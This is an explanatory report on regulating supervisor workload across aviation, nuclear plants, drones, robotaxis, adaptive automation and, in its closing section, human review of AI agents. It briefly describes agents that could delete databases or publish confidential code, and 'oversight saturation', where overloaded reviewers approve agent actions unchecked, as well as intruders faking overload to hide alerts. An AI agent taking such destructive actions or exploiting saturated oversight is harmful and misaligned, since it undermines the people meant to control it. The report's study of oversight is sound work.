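Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, an arrangement called extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs). European rules currently require two pilots on commercial flights in any turbojet aeroplane or any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether the proposal could be as safe as current two-pilot operations. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on two sets of simulator experiments, a survey of pilots, interviews with industry and earlier research.

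In the experiment on fatigue, the pilots flying alone rated their workload at or below a comfortable, busy pace, so the arrangement would have complied with a rule that set only a maximum workload. Yet 80% of the crews reported high fatigue during the solo period. The pilots flying said they were bored throughout it, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

Workload rose when something went wrong and could become high in a complex system failure, although it varied a lot between crews. When a passenger fell ill, pilots who foresaw the extra work and woke their colleague early had a lower workload than those who waited. One pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned.

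The manufacturers' proposal contains a workload limit, since the pilot is supposed to end the solo period when the work becomes too much for one person. But Rutten and colleagues could not give detailed criteria for this decision, because it depends on the flight and the pilot's condition. The second pilot also can't help immediately after waking. Earlier research suggests that sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes, and the second pilot then needs a briefing. Until the briefing is over, the first pilot has more to do than a pilot in a normal two-person crew facing the same problem.

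The experiments did not find that sleep inertia made crews perform worse. Crews handled an engine fire equally well after an interrupted rest, but the second pilot was already awake and in the cockpit by then, and the experiment had few participants.

A sleeping colleague can't notice that the pilot flying has fallen ill. In an older simulation study, pilots took 90 seconds on average to detect a colleague's subtle incapacitation. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could match a human colleague at detecting incapacitation, and no adequate replacement for the second pilot's checks on the first pilot's decisions. They concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

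Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some of the systems meant to support a lone pilot, so the researchers could not judge how well those would work. The study therefore doesn't prove that flying the cruise with one pilot is unsafe. But those who wanted the smaller crew had to show that it was safe, and without that evidence the two-pilot rule stayed. EASA now plans to develop the new cockpit technology in flights with two pilots first, and to consider smaller crews only if the technology proves beneficial there. According to Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, the agency had originally aimed for 2027.

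The pilots' federation IFALPA doubts the risks could ever be reduced to a tolerable level and argues that automation should support two pilots instead of replacing one. Its members' jobs are at stake, but the study's findings are good grounds for doubting the current designs.

### Fixed crews in nuclear control rooms

Before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, a US nuclear plant needed only one operator at the controls and a senior operator on site or on call. The NRC's 1983 rule, 10 CFR 50.54(m), required larger crews. The table shows the minimum number of licensed staff per shift when every reactor on the site is running.

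| Reactors | Control rooms | Senior operators | Operators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

An inspector can check compliance from a shift roster, and the plant doesn't have to prove anything about its operators' workload. A plant with too few people on shift breaks the rule unless its licence conditions allow a temporary deviation. The NRC's *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests*, published in 2005 as NUREG-1791, describes these numbers as including a safety margin, with enough people to run the plant plus one more in case something happens to one of them.

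The numbers are also based on conventional reactors, with no more than three on a site and two to a control room. A company with a different design can ask for an exemption, but it must show that its crew would protect the public at least as well as the standard one. The NRC reviews the request in 11 steps. Reviewers look at how the company divides work between people and machines, what each task demands and which conditions would be hardest for the crew. The most important step is validation, in which the company uses performance tests to show that the proposed crew can do the work.

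The company can use operating experience, simulator trials with people, computer models of human performance, or a combination. It must base its pass criteria on what the crew does. Examples in the guidance include starting a task within 60 seconds of an event, taking no more than 10% longer than the nominal time, and omitting no actions.

The results must also show that the workload is neither "excessively high" nor "minimal". The exemption process is unusual in treating underload as a reason to reject a crew. The NRC doesn't set a number for either term, so the company proposes measures and criteria, and the reviewer decides whether they are reasonable. If the evidence is insufficient, the NRC can ask for more data or changes to the request, and the standard crew is still required in the meantime.

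### NuScale's twelve reactors

The most prominent test of this approach came from NuScale, a US company that designed a plant with up to 12 small reactors run from one control room. The fixed table has no entry for such a plant. The separate requirement for an operator at the controls of each reactor would have meant 12 operators, many with little to do.

NuScale instead tested crews in a simulator of its control room, first with six licensed operators and later with three. In 2021 the NRC accepted a minimum crew of three for all 12 reactors. It also let NuScale drop the shift technical advisor, an engineer who helps the crew assess accidents.

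The NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) gives the agency's reasons for dropping the advisor. They include the simulator test and an analysis of the operators' tasks, but also the control room's design, the operators' training and a second senior operator who could help the supervisor. The plant relied less on operators' actions than older designs did, and the crew would have ample time to call for help without endangering it.

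Those last two reasons are essential, because even 30 difficult simulator scenarios without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%. That uncertainty would be unacceptable at a plant that depended on its operators to prevent a meltdown. The same test is much more persuasive when a late response causes little harm.

NuScale's ratio of three operators to 12 reactors, or one to four, is safe only if the reactors can remain safe without operator action while the crew works out what is wrong. Anyone who cites NuScale as evidence that one person can supervise several complex machines has to check whether their own machines can do the same.

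### Staffing plans under Part 53

In March 2026 the NRC introduced Part 53, a voluntary set of rules for commercial reactors that lets applicants propose their own crew without an exemption. The NRC explains that fixed crew numbers could require "too many or too few operators", depending on the plant's design and the operators' workload. K&L Gates points out in *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) that companies using the older licensing routes still need an exemption.

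The evidence required depends on whether the plant relies on people intervening to keep it safe. If it does, *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* in the Code of Federal Regulations requires the applicant to explain how its operators' numbers, positions and qualifications will keep the plant safe in every mode of operation, and to support the explanation with human factors analyses. If the plant meets the criteria for protecting itself without such help, the applicant only has to show that there will be enough operators to monitor the reactors continually and that someone will always be responsible for them.

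This distinction follows from first asking whether safety depends on the intervention. The staffing paragraphs don't cover workload, so the duty to assess it comes from the required analyses and the NRC's guidance for reviewers.

The NRC approves the staffing plan together with the operating licence and won't grant the licence without an acceptable plan. The plant must then maintain the approved staffing for as long as it operates, so a company can't win approval with a large crew and quietly shrink it after a few trouble-free years.

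The fixed numbers for older plants may change too. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its rules for reactors, from design approval to decommissioning, so operators should check the current text before relying on the table.

### One pilot, one drone

Part 107, the FAA's rule for small drones, has the simplest limit. A person may not fly, be in command of, or act as visual observer for more than one drone at a time. Pilots and inspectors can check compliance by counting drones, without measuring anything.

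The FAA can waive this limit of one drone if the applicant describes the operation and explains why it would be safe, and it can attach conditions to the waiver. Companies that stage drone light shows use such waivers to fly hundreds of drones under one pilot. The drones follow a rehearsed programme over an area closed to the public, and the pilot can stop the show. Inspecting a damaged bridge can take up a pilot's full attention with a single drone, yet the limit allows that flight and treats the light show as an exception. The number of aircraft is therefore a poor measure of workload.

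In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. The proposal replaced the individual pilot with an operations supervisor, who is responsible for the company's flights, and flight coordinators, who oversee them and step in if necessary. It dropped the general limit of one drone per person but capped the size of some fleets, for example at 100 active drones for a delivery company with the simpler of two kinds of approval. A fleet cap limits how many drones could need help at once, but it doesn't set how many people must be available to help. These details may have changed since the proposal, so a company planning its staffing should check what the FAA has adopted.

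### Remote assistance on the road

Rules for driverless cars differ more, because most of them are newer and regulators disagree about what the remote supervisor is for.

| Place | Vehicles per supervisor | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| California | No fixed number | 30 seconds to answer emergency services; two minutes to direct vehicles away from an emergency |
| Germany | No fixed number | "Without delay" for some tasks |
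| United Kingdom | None in the 2024 Act | None in the 2024 Act |
| China | At most three, for fully driverless taxis | None in the national guidelines |

California's time limits protect emergency services. A state law that took effect in July 2026 requires companies to give emergency officials a direct line to a remote human operator. When officials tell a company to keep its vehicles out of an area, the company has two minutes to direct those vehicles to leave or avoid it. Rules from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles set the 30-second limit for answering a call. The long hold times during the San Francisco blackout show why such a rule is needed. But neither limit covers a vehicle's request for help, so a company could answer every call from the fire department promptly while its vehicles wait in a long queue.

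Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a human technical supervisor, who may oversee several vehicles. The supervisor evaluates and approves manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes, and must switch off automated driving without delay when the system indicates the need. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle can bring itself to a safe stop, and the vehicle can't operate without official approval. The law therefore relies mainly on the vehicle to prevent harm when the supervisor responds late.

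The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a licensed operator for journeys in which nobody on board is responsible for the driving. The operator must show it is competent to run the service, and it can lose its licence if it isn't. The Act leaves the detailed requirements to regulations, and the government plans to bring the full scheme into force in 2027. Those regulations, or the conditions of a licence, could still set a ratio of vehicles to supervisors or a response time.

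China has the clearest ratio, with a maximum of three vehicles per remote safety officer. Its Ministry of Transport issued trial guidelines in December 2023 that let fully driverless taxis use these officers in designated areas, with the city government's consent. If all 3,000 of Waymo's vehicles in February 2026 had been on the road at once, this ratio would have required 1,000 supervisors on duty instead of about 70.

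### What US companies disclosed

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance, according to the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office. Markey sent 14 questions to seven companies, and most gave some information about where their supervisors work, what licences they hold and how long signals take to travel. But all seven withheld how often their supervisors intervene, which is the figure a regulator would need most to estimate workload.

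Average one-way signal delays ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for supervisors in the United States and 250 for those overseas. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds and Zoox's was 333, while Aurora and Tesla gave neither an average nor a worst case. Markey's office concluded that each company was effectively setting its own safety threshold. It cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledged that nobody has established the equivalent figure for remote assistance.

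Signal delay also doesn't measure how busy the supervisors are. A vehicle may wait three minutes for a free supervisor, whose answer then takes a quarter of a second to arrive. A regulator that capped only signal delay would leave nearly all of that wait unregulated.

Markey's office also criticised Waymo for being the only company that didn't require its overseas supervisors to hold a US driving licence. A licence is easy to check and may reduce some mistakes, such as misreading the rules on school buses, but it doesn't give a supervisor more time to look. Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate and said he was working on legislation, Axios reported. A law requiring companies to report the number of requests, the time taken to answer them and the longest waits would expose overload better than one regulating only supervisors' location and licences.

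### Does Article 14 imply a workload duty?

The EU's AI Act covers many kinds of AI system and addresses human oversight in general terms. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, monitor its operation, notice anomalies, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

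Article 14 doesn't mention workload. It sets a staffing number only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

The text can still reasonably be read as including a workload duty. Someone who has five seconds for each alert can't properly monitor a system or interpret its output, even with a good stop button. Article 26 strengthens this reading by requiring the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That support arguably includes enough time to do the job.

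The opposite reading also has some support, because Article 14 is mainly about design and a provider can't control how many systems a deployer later assigns to one person. A provider might argue that it has complied once the display is clear and the controls work. The deployer might answer that it followed the provider's instructions, and each could then leave responsibility for the workload to the other.

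The provider could close this gap by stating in its instructions the task demand at which it tested human oversight, such as 20 alerts an hour per person. The deployer would then know when demand on its supervisors exceeded what had been tested. The Act already requires instructions to describe the oversight measures, but it doesn't explicitly require such a figure.

A provider must document its oversight measures before it puts a high-risk system on the market, and authorities can fine companies that break these rules. A regulator would find it hard to prove a breach based on workload alone, because the Act sets no threshold or method of measurement. The duties will not apply to high-risk systems before December 2027. The Act also leaves most cars and aircraft to their own safety laws, so Article 14 will not directly settle how many robotaxis one person may supervise.

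### Counting people or testing performance

The case for fixed ratios is mostly practical. Anyone can count supervisors and vehicles, a company can't argue about the method, and managers may not cut crews below the minimum. Fixed ratios are also useful when nobody has good evidence yet. The NRC's 1983 rule and China's guidelines both date from times when regulators had reason to be cautious.

Companies object that a ratio ignores how much help each machine needs. The hypothetical robotaxi fleet from the earlier power-cut example supports their objection. Under the Chinese ratio, a supervisor with three of its vehicles would normally be busy about 7% of the time, which risks boredom, and about 60% of the time during the power cut, which is manageable. The ratio would therefore suit this fleet's worst hour but waste most of its supervisors' time in all the others. One supervisor for 28 vehicles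 was enough only in normal hours.

A fixed ratio can also discourage improvement, because a company that halves its requests saves nothing on staff. But it stops the company from using up the spare capacity its supervisors may need in a surge.

Performance tests assess the hazard more directly, because they can show whether people notice a failure and respond in time. They can also reveal problems that a workload figure would miss, such as the solo pilots' fatigue. But the applicant usually designs the tests, so it can choose manageable scenarios, its best crews, and measures on which those crews do well.

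The NRC's guidance is meant to prevent this. The scenarios have to challenge the crew, the company must justify leaving out reasonable measures, and the results have to allow for differences between people. But the NRC also acknowledges in the guidance that simulators are often in heavy use and that few people may be qualified to operate a new design. Computer models can fill some gaps, although they often depend on estimates. A reviewer may therefore have to judge a plan on evidence from a few crews.

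Regulators can make tests harder to rig by choosing some scenarios themselves without announcing them. They can also pick the participants from the normal roster, set the pass criteria before the first trial, and require the company to report every trial, including failures. Independent researchers could run the sessions, as they did for EASA. For a remote assistance service, at least one test should trigger help requests from a large part of the fleet at once, with only an ordinary night's staff on duty.

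The two approaches work best together. European airlines must carry two pilots whatever a workload test shows, and the FAA makes manufacturers demonstrate the workload even when they propose a crew of two. A robotaxi regulator could similarly start with a cautious ratio of vehicles to supervisors and let a company exceed it by passing a test. The permit would state the largest number of vehicles per supervisor that the company had tested and the longest time a vehicle may wait for help in a traffic lane.

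The permit should also specify the software, the display and the kinds of request that the test covered, and require a new test when any of these changes significantly. A reactor's design changes slowly, but a robotaxi company may update its software several times a year. Without this condition, the company could keep using its approved ratio long after the test had stopped being good evidence for it.

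## Keeping workload within the limit during operation

A permit can limit how many vehicles each supervisor oversees, but on a wet Friday evening two supervisors may be off sick and a third may be busy with a collision. The company has to notice the shortage and reduce the demand on the remaining supervisors before they start to miss things. Simple rules can handle most of this. More elaborate systems continuously estimate each supervisor's workload and adjust the automation to match.

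### Reducing the demand on a busy shift

The simplest rule is to cap the number of active vehicles according to how many supervisors are on duty. In the invented robotaxi fleet, one supervisor can look after 28 vehicles, so ten can look after 280 and eight can look after 224. The count should include only people who are free to take requests. If one of the ten spends an hour on a collision, utilisation for the other nine rises from 70% to 78%, although the roster is unchanged. A company would normally enforce the cap by not assigning new trips, so if trips last up to 20 minutes, the cap takes that long to have its full effect.

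Ranking the requests works faster. In the earlier example of a power cut, ten supervisors answered requests in order of arrival, and each vehicle waited about 34 minutes. With each answer taking 90 seconds, one of the ten supervisors becomes free every nine seconds on average. A request from a vehicle blocking a fire station could therefore reach a supervisor within seconds if it went straight to the front. The other vehicles would wait only slightly longer, provided that few requests are urgent. Ranking doesn't reduce the total amount of work, and it depends on the vehicle reporting its situation correctly. Low-ranked requests should also move up as they age, or some will never get an answer.

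Vehicles at the back of the queue should wait out of traffic, and the company can call in more supervisors if demand is building slowly. If these measures aren't enough, the company has to stop the service in one district or everywhere.

Waymo did this twice in San Francisco in November 2026. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company paused its service at about 11 a.m. on 18 November after robotaxis got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. A smaller fleet means fewer requests, but it doesn't stop an individual vehicle from driving into deep water.

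Waymo stopped earlier for the next storm, announcing on a Sunday that it would pause rides across the Bay Area from 4 a.m. the next day, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). The company cited forecasts of severe rain, exceptionally high tides and public safety advisories, and did not mention its supervisors' workload. A forecast is still a useful trigger for protecting supervisors, because a company can act on it before any requests arrive.

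### Which signs should trigger action, and who may act

A trigger has to catch a surge early without interrupting the service too often. In the invented fleet of 280 vehicles and ten supervisors, by the queueing formula, the queue would contain five or more vehicles for a total of about 54 minutes on a normal day, which is too often to justify a disruptive response. It would contain 20 or more for only about 15 seconds a day, and in the power cut it would pass 20 in roughly half a minute, so 20 is a more suitable threshold.

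These triggers are invented too, but they show how a company could match each sign with an action and a person:

| Sign | Trigger | Action | Who may act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors available | Fewer than one per 28 active vehicles | Assign no new trips until the ratio recovers | Software, automatically |
| Queue length | Five vehicles waiting for two minutes | Call in staff or borrow them from a quieter city | Shift leader |
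| Queue length | 20 vehicles waiting | Assign no new trips and tell idle vehicles to park | Software, automatically |
| Response time | A vehicle has waited two minutes in a traffic lane | Move it to the front and alert a recovery crew | Any supervisor |
| Response time | Several vehicles have waited ten minutes in traffic lanes | Suspend service in the district | Shift leader |
| Approval speed | One in ten approvals is too fast for a proper check | Send that supervisor no new requests and recheck recent answers | Shift leader |

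The approval trigger is necessary because supervisors can rush without setting off the others. If a request comes with a ten-second video clip, someone who approves it after four seconds can't have watched it all. The company can find the shortest plausible time for each type of request by timing careful supervisors in a simulator. A fast approval isn't necessarily wrong, since some cases are obvious at a glance. The shift leader should respond to a run of fast approvals by reducing the load rather than punishing the supervisor, because supervisors who expect punishment may learn to wait a few seconds before clicking.

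The shift leader must be able to suspend service without a manager's permission, because a late suspension can leave vehicles blocking ambulances, while an unnecessary one loses some fares. Restarting should be harder than stopping. The company might require the queue to stay below five for 15 minutes and then bring vehicles back in batches, since releasing them all at once could refill the queue. Nobody on shift should be able to raise the limit, because the pressure to raise it is greatest on nights when the workload approaches it.

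### Automation that responds to the supervisor's workload

All these triggers respond to the queue or to what supervisors visibly do. Adaptive automation can also respond to an estimate of the supervisor's state. The system repeatedly estimates workload, chooses and makes a change, and checks whether workload has moved in the right direction. It might take over a task, hand one back, or show the same information differently.

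*Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (Aricò, Borghini and colleagues, 2016) tested such a loop with 12 student air traffic controllers near the end of their training in Toulouse. Each student wore an EEG cap and first did three minutes of easy work and three of hard work, so that the program could learn that student's signals and set a threshold. It distinguished the easy periods from the hard ones with 75% accuracy.

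The students then handled two 15-minute traffic scenarios that went from easy to hard. In one of them, the program averaged the EEG signal over 30 seconds and changed the radar display, but not the student's tasks, whenever the result rose above the threshold. The display then showed only critical alerts, highlighted the aircraft that was calling on the radio, drew a shrinking box around aircraft on a collision course, and hid aircraft that would not enter the student's sector.

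The display changed more often in the hard period than in the easy one, as intended. With the adaptive display, reaction times adjusted for the number of aircraft handled were better (p = 0.045), and the EEG measure of workload was lower during the hard period. The students' NASA-TLX ratings were also somewhat lower, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). Each rating covered a whole scenario, including the easy part, which may have diluted any effect.

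The experiment shows that the loop can run in a realistic simulator, but it gives weaker support for using EEG as the trigger. It had no condition with the simpler display always on, or switched on whenever traffic was heavy. Hiding irrelevant aircraft might speed people up whatever the trigger. EEG was also both the trigger and one of the outcomes, and removing objects from a screen could change brain signals without much reducing the controller's work.

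Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, used the same approach to counter underload. Fourteen professional controllers supervised a simulated airport where automation handled nearly everything. Every five minutes, the system checked each controller's EEG for signs of low vigilance. If it found any, it returned some tasks to the controller, enlarged the sector, highlighted aircraft the controller had not looked at, and asked questions about the traffic.

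With this system, the controllers spent 39% of the time in what the EEG program classed as low vigilance, compared with 60% when automation stayed at its highest level. That is a large improvement, but the measure that triggered changes in automation was again also the outcome measure. The program had learned to recognize low vigilance by comparing the first and last five minutes of a dull 15-minute session, so it may have partly learned the difference between being busy and being idle. A safety case needs evidence that controllers notice failures sooner, not just that they are more active.

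### Asking which kind of workload is high

Automating a task relieves an overloaded supervisor only if that task contributes to the overload. A supervisor who is talking to the police while an alarm sounds is overloaded in hearing and speech, so automating a visual task would barely help. Turning the alarm into a flashing icon would help more. Heard and colleagues designed the SAHRTA system around this idea. It estimates visual, auditory and other kinds of workload separately, then uses the estimates to decide whether to automate tasks or change how the person and the machine exchange information.

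SAHRTA automates every task the person isn't doing if the last three estimates all show overload, or if it predicts that performance will fall below 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1 within the next minute. It hands the tasks back if the last three estimates show underload or predicted performance is above 0.85. For alerts, it uses the screen unless the person's visual workload is too high, and sound only when the person's hearing and speech are both free. If either is busy, it postpones the sound for five seconds, and if either is still busy then, it uses the screen alone. It can also let people answer a radio request by speaking instead of using a mouse.

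In a pilot study, 18 people did the multitasking test on four separate screens, ten without SAHRTA and eight with some version of it. In the busiest periods, average performance was 0.56 without SAHRTA and 0.72 when it changed only the alerts and the way people answered. People who used SAHRTA also rated these periods as less demanding.

Several details weaken the result. Only four people tried the version that changed the alerts alone. The speech recognition was simulated, and the system assumed that whatever participants said was correct, so they could not lose points for misheard frequencies. The benefits of the two kinds of help were also not additive. In the busiest periods, people using the combined version kept the fuel at the right level 61% of the time, compared with 68% for people with no help. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason not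 to assume that more adaptation is better.

SAHRTA also did not noticeably raise workload when people had too little to do. It could hand back the tracking task, but it could not create radio calls or gauge failures. A robotaxi company has the same problem at 3 a.m., when there are few real requests to assign.

A follow-up involving SAHRTA's lead author raises the question of whether workload estimates are needed. In *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation*, Singh, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) used records from earlier sessions to train a program to decide when to automate each task. When the program had access to all the information, its decisions depended mostly on the state of the tasks, such as which gauges were out of range. Task state accounted for 71% of the influence on its decisions, compared with 19% for body signals and 10%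 for workload estimates. Training the program for good task performance favours information about the tasks, but good performance is also roughly what a company wants.

Nineteen people then worked with a learned program and with a simple rule that automated a task when estimated workload was too high. They tracked the target more accurately with the learned program and responded to gauges in 9 seconds on average, compared with 12 under the simple rule. But they let the fuel leave its proper range about half as often with the simple rule. A robotaxi company therefore has little reason to buy EEG caps before it has made good use of its queue data.

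### Oscillation, surprise and too much help

Any system that adjusts workload automatically can make it swing back and forth. In a hypothetical example, automation takes over a task when a supervisor's workload rises above 80 on a 100-point scale and hands it back when workload is below 80. If workload is 85 and the task accounts for 20 points, the takeover lowers workload to 65. The system then returns the task at once, workload goes back to 85, and the cycle repeats. Each time, the supervisor has to work out who is doing what, which is extra work. Heard and colleagues note that earlier researchers called this the "yo-yo effect".

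The remedy is to use two thresholds separated by more than the workload the task adds. If the automation hands the task back only when workload falls below 55, returning it raises workload to just under 75, which is still short of 80. SAHRTA has separate thresholds for this reason, but it automates and returns several tasks at once, so the gap has to exceed their combined workload.

SAHRTA's rule of three estimates in a row is also meant to prevent rapid switching, but it gives less protection than it appears to because the estimates overlap. Each five-second update uses the last 30 seconds of data, so the first and third estimates share 20 seconds of it. One burst of noise can therefore affect all three, and waiting for them delays the decision by only ten seconds. Reacting too slowly is also a problem, because a system that reviews its decisions every five minutes can leave someone overloaded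 for that long.

Assistance can also add to workload when it surprises the person receiving it. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) reports an experiment in which people remotely controlled a pair of robot arms. On the first task, their average mental workload rating was 4.3 without assistance, and 5.9 and 6.2 with two kinds of assistance. The paper attributes the difference to people having to learn how the assistance behaves, and to friction when they don't notice that control has shifted. The gap was much smaller on a harder second task, with ratings of 7.4 without assistance and 7.9 and 8.0 with it. A company should therefore let supervisors practise with adaptive automation before it goes live, show clearly which tasks are automated, and avoid handing back a task halfway through.

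Robots also create work when they behave unexpectedly, because supervisors step in when a robot looks as if it is about to crash, even if it would have turned in time. In *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (2018), McPherson, Scobee and colleagues used each supervisor's past interventions to estimate where that person thought a robot became unsafe, then made the robots turn away before reaching that point. In a user study, people made significantly fewer needless interventions than with a standard collision-avoidance system. The robots presumably take slightly longer routes, which seems acceptable if supervisors are short of time.

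The last danger is that the automation takes over too many tasks. A supervisor with 40 requests an hour is overloaded, but one with no requests has nothing to do and soon loses track of the vehicles. Taking over tasks one at a time avoids this but relieves the overload more slowly. A sensible compromise is to take over several tasks at once when workload is far above the limit, and only a few at a time when it is close.

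### Workload as a mathematical constraint

Some engineers try to build the limit into the control system itself, so that it holds at every instant. Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, do this for a pilot and an automatic assistant who fly an aircraft together. The aircraft responds to the sum of their two commands, and a filter between the assistant and the aircraft can change the assistant's command. They define the pilot's workload as:

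workload = (control input)² + (rate of change of control input)²

Large or rapid movements of the controls therefore count as high workload. The filter keeps this measure of workload between an upper and a lower bound, so that the assistant neither overworks the pilot nor leaves them with too little to do.

The filter uses barrier functions to keep workload within its bounds. A barrier function is positive inside a limit and zero at its edge. Here, one measures how far workload is below the upper bound, and another measures how far it is above the lower bound. The filter limits how fast each distance can shrink, in proportion to the distance left, so workload can approach a bound but never cross it. In the simulation described below, the factor was 5 per second. When workload is 0.02 below the upper bound, the gap can close at no more than 0.1 per second, and when it is 0.002 below, at no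 more than 0.01 per second.

Many commands may satisfy these conditions. The filter selects the one closest to the assistant's original command. As an invented example, suppose the conditions allow any value from −0.05 to 0.12. If the assistant's command is 0.30, the filter sends 0.12. If the command is 0.08, the filter sends it unchanged.

A filter like this could fail if its conditions conflicted and left no permissible command. Uzun and Yildiz prevent this by ensuring that zero assistance always satisfies the conditions. They centre the bounds on the workload of a pilot flying without help, and add a third condition that keeps the aircraft close to where that pilot would have flown it. Once assistance stops, the aircraft drifts back towards that path, and the bounds are wide enough to allow for the remaining difference in workload.

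The unassisted pilot is a computer model that runs alongside the real flight and follows the same target. An earlier version of the method calculated the bounds from the real flight. If a faulty assistant pushed the aircraft off course, the pilot's workload changed, the bounds moved with it, and the filter went on accepting the faulty commands. The model receives no assistance, so a fault in the assistant can't affect it. A staffing limit should likewise come from a controlled test rather than last month's average, which may already have drifted.

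### What happened in the F-16 simulation

Uzun and Yildiz tested the filter in a simulation of an F-16 fighter whose pilot tries to follow a changing pitch angle. They gave the pilot a healthy assistant and then four faulty ones. The table shows how much the tracking error changed from when the pilot flew alone.

| Assistance | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | −30.2% | −12.9% |
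| Drifting steadily | +13.8% | +0.9% |
| Frozen at one value | +7.5% | −0.5% |
| Reversed | +61.9% | +11.1% |
| Amplified 35 times | +76.7% | −13.3% |

The amplified assistant made the aircraft unstable and raised the error by 77%. With the filter, the error was 13% lower than for the pilot alone, almost the same as with a healthy assistant. The amplified commands helped once filtered because they point in a useful direction but are far too strong. The reversed assistant works against the pilot, so weakening its commands reduces the harm without making them helpful.

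The filter also makes a healthy assistant less useful. The assistant reduced the error by 30% without the filter but only 13% with it, and the filter altered its commands 58% of the time. A designer could loosen the filter's conditions to recover some of the benefit, but the filter would then constrain faulty commands less as well.

In the simulation, the assistant was usually restricted by the requirement to keep the aircraft near the path the pilot would fly alone, not by the workload bounds. The simulation is therefore better evidence for that requirement than for controlling workload.

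The study also had no human participants. The simulated pilot is a short equation with fixed settings that leaves out fatigue, confusion and distraction. The workload measure is the effort of moving the controls, which is a poor measure of mental workload even in a cockpit and useless for supervisors who mostly watch and think.

Switching off the assistance is a reasonable last resort for a trained pilot, who can fly without it, but a supervisor of 28 robotaxis couldn't drive them all if their automation were switched off. The nearest equivalent is for the vehicles to park safely, and a company that wants a guarantee like the one in the F-16 simulation has to make sure they can always do so.

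### Estimating load from the ship

*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes a way to estimate workload for someone who can't wear sensors and has no time for questionnaires. Its example is a submarine sailor who helps run the combat system and also watches a security display for a network of nearly a thousand devices. An AI system investigates suspicious activity and sends the sailor far more alerts, with step-by-step explanations, than anyone could read. Many are trivial, such as outdated printer software, and some never clear, so the sailor learns to ignore the display.

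Conklin and colleagues use telemetry that the submarine already records to rate the load as low, medium or high. The load is high if the submarine is at periscope depth, is tracking more than 15 nearby vessels or has made three or more manoeuvres in the past hour. A powered weapon or a person overboard also makes it high. Running deep or taking part in a training exercise suggests a low load. Strictly, the rating estimates task demand rather than workload, since it does not account for who is on watch.

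The system combines the sailor's workload with the risk of each alert and chooses one of four responses. It can handle and log the alert itself, prompt the sailor to check the riskiest step, request a full review, or send the alert to experts ashore. As workload rises, an alert has to be more serious to reach the sailor.

Load is highest when the submarine is shallow, in crowded waters and restricting its transmissions. This is also when an intrusion would do the most damage and help from shore may be out of reach. The system would therefore show the sailor less when attention matters most. Showing everything would not solve this problem, because an overloaded sailor would ignore most of it.

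Conklin and colleagues partly address this by estimating the submarine's exposure to attack separately from workload, mainly from whether its outside connections are active. High exposure lowers the threshold for showing alerts, while high workload raises it only for low-value ones. When both are high, the outcome depends on how important the alert is and whether the shore is reachable. This is sensible, but it makes the AI's judgement of importance decisive when the sailor has the least time to check it. They therefore want the system to keep every alert it handles on its own for later audit, and to send the sailor occasional samples that require a proper review. They also exclude some signals that an attacker could influence, such as how fast the display changes, from the workload estimate, because an intruder could use them to fake an overload and keep real alerts off the screen.

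Nobody has tested the system. Conklin and colleagues' central hypothesis is that telemetry can predict when people review alerts badly, and they say the thresholds need calibrating. A robotaxi company could run such a test more easily than a navy could. It already records rainfall, road closures and the number of vehicles in each district, and it could plant test requests on calm and difficult evenings. If supervisors missed more of these requests when the telemetry indicated high load, even with a short queue, the company could use that signal to reduce its fleet before the queue grew.

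## Limiting how much people must review when they supervise AI agents

The submarine sailor in the last example gets more step-by-step explanations from an AI system than anyone could read. Many software developers now have much the same problem when they supervise AI agents. These programs use language models to plan how to reach a goal, then carry out the plan by running commands, editing files or using websites. An agent can delete a database or publish confidential code, so someone has to approve its riskier actions or check its work.

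### How reviewing an agent differs from helping a vehicle

An AI agent waiting for an answer usually delays only its own task, while a waiting robotaxi may block a street, so slow answers matter less than hasty ones when people supervise agents. Overload is also harder to see with agents. Vehicles queue when remote supervisors fall behind, but a developer who falls behind can clear any number of requests by clicking "approve". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in unnoticed long before a failure gets through.

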